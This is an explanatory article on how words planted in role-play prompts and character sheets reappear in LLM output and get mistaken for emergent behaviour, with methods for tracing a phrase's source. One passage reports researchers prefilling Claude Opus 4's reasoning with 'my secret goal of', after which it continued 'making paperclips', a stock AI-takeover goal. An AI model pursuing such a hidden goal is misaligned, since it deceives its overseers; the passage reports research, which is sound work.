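# Planted prompt words mistaken for emergent behaviour in LLM role-play, and how to trace where a phrase came from

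## What a role-play prompt contains and what counts as emergence

A large language model takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. Given the opening of a play, it writes more of the play, which is why people use these models to voice characters in chat apps, games and simulated towns. The characters sometimes do things nobody expected, such as settling on a strange greeting or founding a small religion, and readers report that the characters came up with it on their own. In some of these cases, the words were already in the text the model received before the first line of dialogue. To identify those cases, you need to know what that text contains and what someone is claiming when they call a phrase emergent.

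### How a model comes to play a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual account. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), a model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Every line a character speaks is produced this way. To create a particular character, a developer places a description of the part before the conversation, usually with some sample dialogue. Shanahan and colleagues call this passage "invisibly prepended", since the user sees only the conversation that follows it. A model that has generalised well from human writing then continues roughly as someone fitting the description would talk.

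"Role play with large language models" compares a model's role-play to improvised theatre. The prompt opens with a short description of the character, which the conversation extends and can overwrite, so an odd phrase in turn three becomes part of the text the model continues from in turn four. The rest of the character comes from the training text, including the stock figures in its novels, screenplays and interviews.

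That account deals mainly with base models, which have been trained only on raw text. Companies train their products further, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the account to cover this. It says that the first round of training teaches a model many characters, and later rounds refine one of them, the helpful assistant. Whether a model has beliefs or aims of its own behind the characters is a separate dispute. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, in progress) finds that there are several role-play views, some of which may conflict, and no easy experiment to decide between them. A phrase can be traced without settling that dispute, because whether it was in the prompt doesn't depend on which view is right.

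### What the model receives

The system prompt contains instructions from whoever sets up the model, and readers of the output often don't see it. The character sheet gives the character's name, history, traits, manner of speech, and sometimes sample lines. A setting text may describe the place and the situation.

SillyTavern is a program for chatting with characters that a language model plays. According to its *Character Design* guide, the program sends the name, description, personality summary and scenario from the character's sheet with every request for a reply. It sends the character's first message once, at the start, and by default keeps the example dialogue only until the chat history needs the space. A model can take in a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long chat the early exchanges drop out. At turn forty the model may no longer receive turn two but still receive the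 whole description, so a phrase that first appears late in the chat can come straight from the sheet.

The character's designer also writes the first message, in the character's voice, so in a saved chat it can look just like something the model produced. The personality summary for the guide's sample character, Aqua, includes "likes to get drunk", and in her example dialogue she gushes about the pub. A user who notices that Aqua keeps bringing up the pub therefore learns very little about the model.

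Simulations with several agents add more text to the prompt. An agent here is a model plus the code that runs it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls that code the harness. It constructs the prompts and manages what the agent carries over from earlier steps, among other jobs. In Generative Agents, the simulated town of 25 characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023, each agent began with a persona and a memory. The system then recorded everything the agent went through and drew on that record for later behaviour. Messages from other agents enter the prompt too. Some agents also read instruction files, such as SOUL.md and SKILL.md in the agent program OpenClaw.

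Seed material is everything supplied before a run begins: the system prompt, character sheets, setting text, starting memories and instruction files. Planted words are words or phrases in the seed material that later appear in the output. They don't have to be planted deliberately, and most people who plant a phrase don't realize they have done so.

### A harbour town

In an invented example, five agents running on the same model play residents of a harbour town. All five receive a setting text in which the sea wall "holds". Each agent also receives a character sheet that the other four do not, and in one sheet the character "keeps the tally of the drowned". Nothing in the seed material concerns greetings.

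After forty turns, the agents greet one another with "the tally holds". An observer who has read the conversation but none of the seed material reports an emergent ritual.

### What the observer is claiming

Calling a phrase or practice emergent means claiming that it arose from the agents' interaction and that neither the seed material nor a human operator supplied it. A stronger claim also rules out the training data as a source.

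Researchers who study conventions define emergence differently. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) use the word for cases where purely local interactions lead to coordinated behaviour across a population "without the intervention of any centralized institution". They call this a strict definition and note that their field also uses the word more loosely, for instance where experimenters reward the whole group for agreeing. Both uses concern how a group comes to agree, not where the candidate words come from.

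Their own experiment is a version of the "naming game": two agents meet at random, each picks an option from a list, and both gain points if they match and lose points if they differ. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) reprints a prompt from the experiment in which the options are the letters F and J. The experimenters supplied both options, and the behaviour they call emergent is the population settling on one of them. The presence of F and J in the prompt doesn't count against that claim, though there are other objections to it.

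An emergence claim therefore needs to be split into separate claims about wording (the words used), practice (what the agents do with them) and spread (how the words pass from agent to agent). In the harbour town, the case for emergent wording is weak, because "tally" and "holds" were both in the seed material and only their combination is new. The case for an emergent practice is stronger, since nobody wrote anything about greetings. The evidence for spread differs between the two words. Four of the agents never received the sheet with "tally" in it, so they probably picked the word up from messages. All five had "holds" from the start, so the fact that they all used it is not evidence that it spread.

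Small changes to the set-up would alter these verdicts. If the one sheet had its owner greeting people with "the tally holds", the wording and the practice would both come from the seed material, but the phrase's spread to the other four agents could still be emergent. If the setting text also had the townspeople copying each other's greetings, little would be left to call emergent.

Every simulation has some seed material, so requiring none would be too strict. Van Duijn and colleagues treat scripted roles and open-ended simulation as differing in degree, with design choices that "seed the outcomes" even at the open end. They leave open how far prompts and scaffolding influence such simulations. A narrower, more useful question is whether the seed material contained this wording, this practice, or a push towards this kind of spread.

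### Where an odd phrase can come from

There are at least seven candidates.

- Exact words in the seed material. When they reappear just as they stood, that is verbatim carry-over.
- Associations of those words. A prompt word can draw related matter into the output without being repeated itself, an effect that researchers call semantic leakage. A sheet about the drowned might bring in bells and lanterns that nobody wrote down.
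- Another agent's message. This explains how the second speaker got the phrase, and leaves open where the first one got it.
- A human operator, who may type a line as one of the characters or edit a memory halfway through. An operator who regenerates replies until a striking one turns up, and keeps that one, has had a hand in the result as well.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) describes characters that a user sets up with a one-line prompt ("You are now a British nobleman") and also systems such as Character-LLM, whose developers built role-play into the training itself. A catchphrase learned that way need not appear in any prompt.
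- Pretraining, the first and largest round of training, on a vast body of human writing. Sea stories presumably contain plenty of superstitious greetings.
- The interaction itself, where agents adapt to one another and the group arrives at something that no single agent would have produced. Flint Ashery and colleagues report a good candidate: agents that showed no preference between options when tested alone formed populations that favoured one option over the other.

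A single sentence can draw on most of these sources, because each new token depends on all the preceding text and on everything that training has left in the model. For example, Marks and colleagues introduced the idea of a secret goal themselves when they wrote the start of the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, up to the words "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". The researchers reasonably trace the paperclips to pretraining, since paperclips are a stock item in stories about AI takeover and they find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged that goal.

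Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Training data, system prompts and examples within the conversation can each strengthen or weaken these patterns. If all three can lead to the same internal state, a reader can't tell from the output which one did.

In a group, a word from one agent's character sheet can spread to the other agents' prompts. Once the agent who keeps the tally says "tally", the word appears in those prompts as a message, and perhaps later as a memory. By turn forty, each agent's prompt may contain "tally" dozens of times, though only one agent's sheet includes it. The next "tally" then can't be attributed to the sheet or the conversation alone, but it is still worth finding the first use.

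### Why the transcript is not enough

The same forty turns could have come about in other ways, and an observer reading only the transcript couldn't tell which had happened. The sheets might have been blank, and an operator posing as a resident might have typed "the tally holds" at turn five. The model might have been fine-tuned on maritime fiction. Or the agents might have come up with the greeting themselves, without any particular source.

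*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes the general point that, in simulations of this kind, the appearance of a pattern does not identify which candidate rule produced it, so evidence has to come from changing something and measuring the effect. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that modellers can hardly isolate causes at all, because the output depends on prompt design, conversational context and the model's hidden dynamics all at once. That seems too pessimistic for a single phrase, where the test may only require deleting one sentence, but it is a fair worry for the large social patterns the paper discusses.

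Even the full prompt may not show whether a behaviour is emergent. Barrie and Törnberg showed the naming-game instructions to fourteen models and asked what they described. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move, and many also predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore have been reproducing textbook results, which would look the same as a new convention forming. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the models took the set-up to be a two-player game, and that agents who stuck with their first successful choice would prevent a larger population from agreeing. They added that no one can predict the winning letter just from knowing the game. That last point seems right, and it defends part of their result. Both sides had the prompt and the code, and no one could have raised these points from the transcript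 alone.

### Why the difference matters for evaluation

People study role-play partly to learn what a model does by default. Reporting a planted phrase as spontaneous presents an effect of the prompt as default behaviour. A developer who reads that agents left to themselves form rituals about the dead may look for a tendency in the model, when the cause was one line on a character sheet.

The error can be large. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of simulated societies whose September 2026 version covers 576 studies, includes a rerun of an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2024) on how belief in fake news spreads among agents. The original prompt told the agents to show confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. With that instruction, 56% of the agents ended up believing the fake news, compared with 33% without it. Both figures had a wide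 spread, but a gap of about 16 points remained when the auditors reworded the prompts. The instruction therefore accounts for a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

The frequency of such steering is less certain. Six language models judging prompts for the audit flagged 50.6% of those they examined as steering the agents too hard. Their agreement with human judges was only moderate (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they tended to flag personality traits that the humans accepted as a normal part of giving agents varied characters. However, many papers never released their prompts, so nobody could check those.

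The disagreement over personality traits bears directly on character sheets. Whether seed material is a fault depends on the claim being made. *The PIMMUR Principles* gives the example of a game about contributing to a common pot. Making most of the agents selfish would spoil a general study of how agents behave in the game, but would be proper in a study of how selfish people behave in it. In the harbour town, the line about the keeper of the drowned can stay in the character sheet if the question is what a town does with such a keeper, but it has to be removed first if the question is whether the model invents rituals unprompted.

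## Experiments on how prompt words return in the output

Deleting a line from a character sheet matters only if the line was affecting what the model wrote. Researchers have measured such effects mostly outside role-play, using prompts of one or two sentences in which they could change a single word. The results range from prompt words repeated verbatim to semantic leakage, where a prompt word brings related ideas into the output.

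### Copying a phrase word for word

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that initially describes the token and its position. Each layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads, which are small components within the layers, contribute much of what is added. They give each earlier position in the text a weight and bring in information from the positions with high weights. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

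Some heads continue repeated patterns, and researchers call these induction heads. Suppose a character sheet mentions "the ember oath", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. Two hundred lines later, the character's reply has got as far as "ember". The model can then reach "oath" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" adds a record to the position of "oath" in the sheet: the token before this one was "ember".
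2. In a later layer, the induction head works on the newest token, the second "ember". It gives a high weight to any earlier position whose record matches, and so lands on "oath".
3. The head carries "oath" over to the current position and raises its probability as the next token.

The procedure takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the two positions share no information until the early layer has linked them. It does not depend on what an ember oath is. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with a learned association, such as the one between "Michael" and "Jordan", because the head completes whatever sequence the text contains. A newly invented creed can therefore be copied from a character sheet into the output even though no training text included it.

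Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in 2021, in a two-layer model that had only attention components. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues presented evidence that induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as models get much better at using what is in their prompts. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the heads by switching them off in models that had learned to predict artificial token sequences from the prompt alone. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) predicted no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse. Switching off an equal number of other heads made little difference to any of the models.

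The three-step account fits small models best. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' internal workings, cautions that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. Copying may also depend on more than a few specialised heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads one by one, starting with those that copied least, and copying ability declined almost linearly from the first removal.

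*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that models also have a route that copies meaning. Alongside the heads that copy token by token, it identifies "concept induction heads", which attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word. The two sets barely overlapped. Feucht and colleagues gave four models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms, and switched off one set of heads at a time. Without the token heads, Llama-2-7B (a Meta model) could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. Without the concept heads, it translated badly and found fewer synonyms, but could still copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words with either set switched off, since either route can carry them. Two other models behaved similarly, and the results for the fourth, Pythia, were less clear.

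They also asked Llama-2-7B to copy a long literary sentence after switching off 32 token heads. The model paraphrased the sentence instead, keeping "opalescent light" and the "fiery orb" but changing the word order and dropping a clause. So a model can reproduce the content of a planted line in different words, and rewording is no evidence that the model composed the line itself.

### Words that return without a cue

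The induction circuit makes "oath" more likely only after the character says "ember". In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found a looser effect that works without such a cue, which they call contextual entrainment. Any token that has appeared in the prompt becomes more likely later on, whether or not it is relevant. They put a short text in front of a question, such as the colour of a mango's flesh, and compared the model's probabilities with and without that text. Putting the single random word "Promotion" before the mango question raised the probability of "Promotion" as the answer. The effect held in all five models they tried, and was stronger for false statements than for true ones.

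The extra text could make the distracting tokens 10 to 100 times more likely, but their probabilities usually stay small because they typically started between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Even so, a small probability can matter over a long reply. If a word's probability at every position rose from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the word would appear at least once in about 39% of 500-token replies, up from 0.5%. That figure is too high for any actual chat, because a word like "ember" wouldn't fit equally well at all 500 positions. But entrainment could plausibly lead to the first use of an odd word from the sheet, and the induction heads can then supply the rest of the phrase.

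Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to whole sentences and 26 models. They put "Paris is part of France" in the prompt, asked which country Tokyo is in, and measured how much more likely the Paris sentence became as an answer. Across the six models for which they report an average, the log-probability per token rose by 2.02, making each token about seven and a half times as likely. Induction presumably contributes, because the measurement feeds the model the sentence one token at a time, and each token cues the next.

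The models' actual answers changed as well. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4% of factual questions correctly with no added text, but 22.4% when the prompt contained a false statement about the subject of the question. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell less, from 79.2% to 55.3%.

Model size has no single effect, so a larger model may still repeat prompt words or produce text related to them. Liu and Chu found that the pull towards repeating an opinion sentence weakened in larger models, from 3.91 to 3.35 across Alibaba's Qwen3 family, while the prompt's influence on related sentences it did not contain grew. They infer that smaller models rely more on the repeated tokens and larger ones more on topic and style. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for random words. In Pythia, the pull of a meaningless word rose from 1.68 at 410 million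 parameters to 2.78 at 12 billion, while the pull of related text shrank.

Researchers can weaken entrainment by switching off a small share of the attention heads, but they disagree over whether the same heads are responsible for every kind of fact. Niu and colleagues found largely separate sets for different kinds of fact, while Liu and Chu found a shared set, 2% to 4% of the heads, whose removal roughly halved the effect. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) explains that if the sets are separate, removing the effect may require a new search for each kind of fact. These findings don't help a reader who has only a transcript, and people who use a model through a company's website can't switch off its heads.

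### Semantic leakage

*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "semantic leakage" for the undue influence of a prompt word's meaning on the output, where the connection is stronger than natural text would lead one to expect. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o that a man likes yellow and had it complete a sentence about his job. It made him a school bus driver. For a man who likes koalas, the completion gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. The literal meaning of an idiom can also leak into the output. In one example, a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak, and the completion had her staying at home the next day with a hurt ankle.

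Gonen and colleagues compared a model's completions of 109 test prompts with its completions of matching control prompts. Each test prompt contains a concept that is irrelevant to the completion ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is"), and its control leaves the concept out ("His favorite food is"). They then checked which of the two completions was closer in meaning to the concept, in this case "koalas".

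To measure closeness, they used embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a formula then scores how alike two lists are. Each pair counts as 1 if the completion with the concept in the prompt is closer to the concept, 0 if the control completion is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average over all pairs, as a percentage:

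Leak-Rate = (closer pairs + half the tied pairs) / all pairs × 100%

In a hypothetical test with 40 pairs of completions, the completion whose prompt contains the concept is closer to that concept in 26 pairs, further from it in 10, and tied in 4. Each tie counts as half, so the Leak-Rate is (26 + 2) / 40 = 70%.

A concept with no influence would still win about half the pairs by chance, so a score of 50% indicates no leakage. The 70% score could therefore mean that leakage decided only 40% of the pairs, with 16 of the 40 leaking reliably and the other 24 splitting evenly. The score also ignores how strong the leakage is, so an output that drifts slightly towards koalas counts as much as one that mentions eucalyptus.

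Gonen and colleagues tested 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used four temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each token, and sampled ten completions per prompt where possible. Every model had rates above 50% on all three similarity measures. On one of these, BERTScore, the rates ranged from 66.8% to 78.1%.

Instruction-tuned models leaked more than their base versions. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the rate was 69.6% in the base version and 78.1% in the tuned one. The gap was smaller in the other pairs and not statistically significant in one, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Gonen and colleagues suggest that tuning may reward leaky answers because they are less generic and seem more informative, but they had not tested this. The finding doesn't contradict Liu and Chu, whose tuned models were better at resisting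 a misleading sentence, because their factual questions had right answers, whereas a detail like a man's favourite food can be invented. Role-play is much closer to inventing such details, and most chat products use tuned models.

In the Llama models, leakage was also strongest at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable token. Random sampling therefore can't explain the eucalyptus, at least in those models.

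Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study then judged the pairs for two of the models. They agreed well with each other (a Kendall's tau of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately with BERTScore (0.39). They also found the effect, though it was somewhat smaller than the automatic scores imply. Their judgments gave the larger tuned Llama 3 a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic measures.

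The part of the study closest to role-play used names. Asked for a short story about a child named Coral, GPT-4o set it in a coastal town called Seaview and gave her a basket for collecting seashells. Across 23 such names, the Leak-Rate was between 60.9% and 78.7%, depending on the measure, even with the name itself removed from the text before scoring. Gonen and colleagues accept that leakage isn't good or bad in itself, and a human author might well send a girl called Coral to the beach. Whether or not the seashells improve the story, they can be traced partly to the name in the prompt.

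### When repetition passes for association

A Leak-Rate can count both repetitions of the prompt word and words related to it, because a completion that repeats the word is also very close to it in meaning. Smilga (2025) encountered this problem in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* when studying whether smaller models leak less. She tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the original 109 prompts and 720 new ones about colours.

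On the original prompts, the BERTScore rates were 69.3%, 75.2%, 83.0% and 74.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. The 3-billion-parameter model looks much leakier than the others. Smilga read its output and found that it kept repeating the prompt, more than any of the other models did. For example, it described the candles on a cake with "tangerine orange" icing as "tangerine orange" too.

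Her colour prompts show the problem. When the prompt named a colour and the blank also called for a colour, which made repeating easy, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 84.4% and the 7-billion-parameter model 58.4%. When the blank called for something else, such as a job, the smaller model scored 70.5% and the larger one 88.5%, although the smaller model stayed slightly ahead on the other similarity measure. The score also counts some sensible repetition as leakage, such as a later mention of "a green house" when the house in the prompt is green.

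The smallest model usually had the lowest or second-lowest rate, apparently because the concept had little effect on its output. Whatever colour the house was, the model wrote that she saw a tree in the yard. Smilga concludes that leakage tends to rise with size below 7 billion parameters, though not in a straight line. Her data can support about that much, since they cover only four models at one temperature setting and repetition inflated one of the scores. The more useful lesson for tracing is to count exact repeats separately before scoring similarity.

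### Words the model was told to keep out

Character sheets often list things a character must not say, such as any mention of her brother or, for another character, that he is the murderer. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested how well such instructions suppress a prompt word's influence on the output. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. A second copy of the model then received one word and two stories, each written with a different secret, and had to pick the story written with that word, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

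The 15 secret words included "violin", "patience" and "invoice". The guesser saw each pair of stories in both orders, which cancels out any bias toward the first story. In a separate test, the guesser read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word.

| Model that wrote the stories | Correct picks, told not to reveal the word | Correct picks, told to avoid every association | Exact word named (of 30) |
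|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

No story contained its secret word. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and the guesser guessed the word on the first attempt.

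Holtzman and West say that all seven models leak, because they count scores reliably below 50% as reverse leakage. That seems right for the five highest-scoring models but doubtful for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. When Opus and DeepSeek read GPT-5.4's stories, they picked correctly 43% and 50% of the time, so other readers could detect little or no leakage. Gemini's score was only just distinguishable from chance.

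The ban on hinting did have some effect. When the models were told only "your word is" followed by the word, the guesser matched the stories 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models in the main analysis. The ban lowered that rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by far more for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the rate was 78% with or without the ban.

A stronger instruction, to avoid any theme or image connected with the word, pushed most scores far below 50%, meaning the stories looked less like the secret word than an unrelated story did. Told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety. Under the same instruction, Sonnet wrote about lighthouse keepers in 10 or 11 of its 15 stories, but about a hospital waiting room when the word to hide was "lighthouse". The guesser named the word only 2 times in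 210, down from 45. The strong instruction therefore protects the secret from a casual reader, but it still shapes the story. An observer who sees only the stories might report that the model is obsessed with lighthouse keepers, when part of the cause was an instruction about something else.

Short jokes did not leak the secret word, since several models told the same stock joke whatever the word was. Opus told one about atoms for 11 of its 15 secret words. Only Llama's essays clearly leaked the word. A story requires many free choices of setting, character and image, and the secret word can influence each one. Role-play involves at least as many choices.

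Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, instructed Llama-3.1-8B "Do not mention" followed by a concept, then asked it to describe a related scene. The ban reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned the concept from 10% to zero. Descriptions written under the ban were still closer in meaning to the concept than those written without it, though the effect was small (0.012 on their similarity scale).

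They also found that simple classifiers could still detect the banned concept inside the model. This is partly unsurprising, because several of the tests included the positions of the prompt's own words, among them the banned words. They acknowledge that their results don't show that this internal trace caused the drift in the output. They found no general version of the human "white bear" effect, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it stronger than an ordinary mention would.

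Their 10% figure matters when tracing a phrase. If one arctic description in ten would have included a polar bear anyway, finding "polar bear" in both the prompt and the output doesn't prove that the prompt caused it.

### A concept attached to someone else

Semantic leakage might occur because a model infers too much about a person from a detail in the prompt, such as a man's love of koalas. If so, the effect should vanish when the rest of the prompt is about someone else. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with 246 concepts in three arrangements. Two kept the same person throughout, one using pronouns and the other a name. The third changed the person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is".

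Changing the person made little difference. All nine models still had a Leak-Rate above 50% when the concept belonged to Henry and the question was about Michael, and four leaked more than when the person stayed the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that a concept only has to be present in the prompt to leak.

The same pattern appeared with gender stereotypes. After a sentence in which someone walks past a stereotypically feminine place or thing, such as a cosmetics store, the models called that person female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% after a neutral sentence. Across all the gendered concepts, merely having the concept in the scene shifted the models' answers 73% as much as having the person engage with it.

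The Henry and Michael result might also occur because the models treat everything in a very short prompt as relevant. When a text has only two sentences, a reader assumes that the first is there for a reason, and "Henry likes koalas" has no obvious purpose unless it bears on what follows. A human asked to finish the line might also mention eucalyptus, as a joke. The experiment shows that leakage doesn't depend on a profile of one person, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

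### From two sentences to a full role-play

These results suggest that one character's traits can affect how another character speaks. When a single model plays every character, all the character sheets are in one prompt. If the innkeeper's sheet says she keeps bees, the blacksmith may start talking about honey and stings. Someone who checks only the blacksmith's sheet won't find the source and may call the habit spontaneous. When each agent has its own prompt, as in the harbour town, the contents of one agent's private sheet can reach the others only through what that agent says or does.

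Telling a character not to mention something can also plant it. "Never speaks of the fire" puts the word "fire" in the prompt at every turn. Judging by the experiments, the character will probably avoid the word, but with some models smoke, ash or frequent rain is fairly likely to appear in her scenes.

Role-play differs from all these tests in that a character sheet is supposed to influence what its character says. Gonen and colleagues counted influence as leakage only where the concept was irrelevant. By that standard, the innkeeper's mentions of bees are intended and the blacksmith's are leakage, even though both came from the seed material.

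How strong these effects are in a long role-play is unknown. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept their prompts short, because a long text contains many signals and it is hard to tell which one changed the output. They leave long contexts to future work. Holtzman and West suspect that other influences in a richer prompt could mask a secret, and one of their results is consistent with this. When they told Llama 4 to concentrate on a decoy word, the guesser's success with the real secret dropped to 51%, while the decoy became detectable 71% of the time. A line about bees among three thousand words of setting would compete with many other influences. But mentions of honey can also accumulate in the prompt, as "tally" did in the harbour town. None of these experiments ran several agents in conversation over dozens of turns, so they can't show whether masking or repetition has the stronger effect.

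GPT-4's Leak-Rate was 61.2%, 70.8% or 84.4%, depending on which similarity measure Gonen and colleagues applied to the same outputs, so rates from different studies are comparable only if the prompts and the measure match. A Leak-Rate also describes a batch of prompts, so a rate of 78% doesn't show whether the blacksmith in one role-play mentions honey in line thirty because the innkeeper keeps bees. Testing that requires replacing the bees with goats in the full role-play and running it again.

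## Comparing the output with the prompt and the logs

Rerunning a role-play takes time and money, and is sometimes impossible because a company has withdrawn the model or the agents belong to strangers. Before trying, an investigator can learn a good deal from existing texts. The investigator collects everything the model could read, searches it for the phrase and its parts, compares how often the phrase appears in this role-play and in the same model's others, and traces how it spread from its first speaker to the rest.

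### Collecting what the model could read

The relevant prompt is the text that the software sent with each request, which can differ from the files on the developer's disk. The software may include only some memories, replace old conversation with a summary, or add web search results. The model itself often writes the summary, so a word from a character sheet can enter the summary and stay in the prompt long after the message that first contained it has dropped out.

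Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe a system with several of these complications. Lita is a companion chatbot that they ran for colleagues on Slack. The prompts for its replies included its character instructions, but the separate prompt it used to write notes about itself did not. The instructions originally had one line against sounding like a poem, gained a list of banned expressions on 6 March 2026, and changed again on 9 March. To explain a reply from February, an investigator would need the February version.

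The prompts for Lita's replies also contained eight of its notes about itself. These were meant to be the best-established notes, but because of a programming fault they were the eight oldest still in the store. Anyone who relied on the design would have searched the wrong notes.

For the harbour town, a complete collection contains the setting text, the five character sheets, and every message and memory that entered each agent's prompt, sorted by agent and turn. If any of this is missing and the investigator doesn't find the phrase, they can report only that it is absent from the surviving files.

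### Searching for the phrase and its parts

The exact phrase "The tally holds" does not appear in the seed material, but "tally" and "holds" both do. The keeper's sheet contains "keeps the tally of the drowned", and in the setting text the sea wall "holds". An investigator who searched only for the exact phrase would wrongly rule out the prompt as its source.

A search for shared fragments would catch this. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) gives a simple procedure for one:

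1. Take the first word of the output and find every place where it occurs in the prompt.
2. From each of those places, count how many of the following words also agree, and keep the longest run.
3. Jump to the first word after that run and start again. If a word has no match, move on by one.

For "the tally holds", the procedure finds "the tally" in the keeper's sheet and then "holds" in the setting text, so the two matches cover the whole phrase.

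Short matches are weak evidence of copying, though. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of seven models' written reasoning on long problems also appeared in the prompt. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, between 20.0% and 43.7% of the 3-grams (runs of three consecutive units, such as words) were also in the prompt. At 64,000 tokens, the share reached 70.8% for one model. Copying facts out of a problem is a sensible way to solve it, so these rates don't carry over to role-play. A longer prompt also gives more chances for an accidental match. Longer runs are better evidence. At 64,000 tokens, more than half of one model's 10-grams matched the prompt, which is hard to explain by chance.

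An investigator can measure accidental matching by running the same search with a text that can't be the source. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used this control on research papers that models had written from another paper's title and abstract. To find out whether the models had memorised the rest of the original, the study looked for shared runs of 8 and 13 words, excluded any that also appeared in the abstract, and repeated the comparison with an unrelated paper. The generated papers shared almost no 13-word runs with their originals outside the abstract, and none with the unrelated papers. A search for planted words has to keep matches with the supplied text, because that text is the possible source, but the same control works. The investigator searches the harbour-town transcript for fragments of another town's character sheets and counts the matches.

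The rarity of a matching phrase is a better guide to its source than length alone. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds verbatim matches between a model's output and its training data. The tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each matching run and keeps the runs with the smallest products. Keeping the longest runs instead led it to retrieve less relevant documents. Suppose "the" makes up one word in 20, "and" one in 40, "in" one in 50 and "tally" one in 10,000. The product for "and in the" is then one in 40,000, and for "the tally" one in 200,000, so the two-word match deserves attention before the three-word one.

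The search also has to cover other forms of the words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that a model may vary a stock phrase with a synonym or a different inflection, and proposes comparing texts after reducing every word to its dictionary form. In the harbour town, this would also match "tallies" and "tallied". Finding synonyms such as "the count stands" requires a list or a similarity score, and the search also has to cover translations if the sheets and the dialogue are in different languages. Line breaks and hyphens can hide matches too. The study of generated papers attributes some of its leftover overlap to them, because they probably stopped its filter from recognising text copied from the abstract.

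Matching by meaning is much less reliable than matching by wording. Ikeda and Ishikawa asked two people whether the second note in each of 100 pairs of Lita's notes added anything to the first. Both had the same written instructions, but they agreed barely more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.02). When a language model judged the most similar pairs, three wordings of the question gave match rates of 100%, 6.7% and 40%. An investigator who counts paraphrases should therefore decide what counts as one before looking, and keep those counts separate from the exact and inflected matches.

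### Comparing frequencies

In the harbour-town transcript, "tally" occurs 180 times in 60,000 words, compared with 6 times in 60,000 words of unrelated role-play by the same model. This thirtyfold difference suggests that something specific to this run raised the count.

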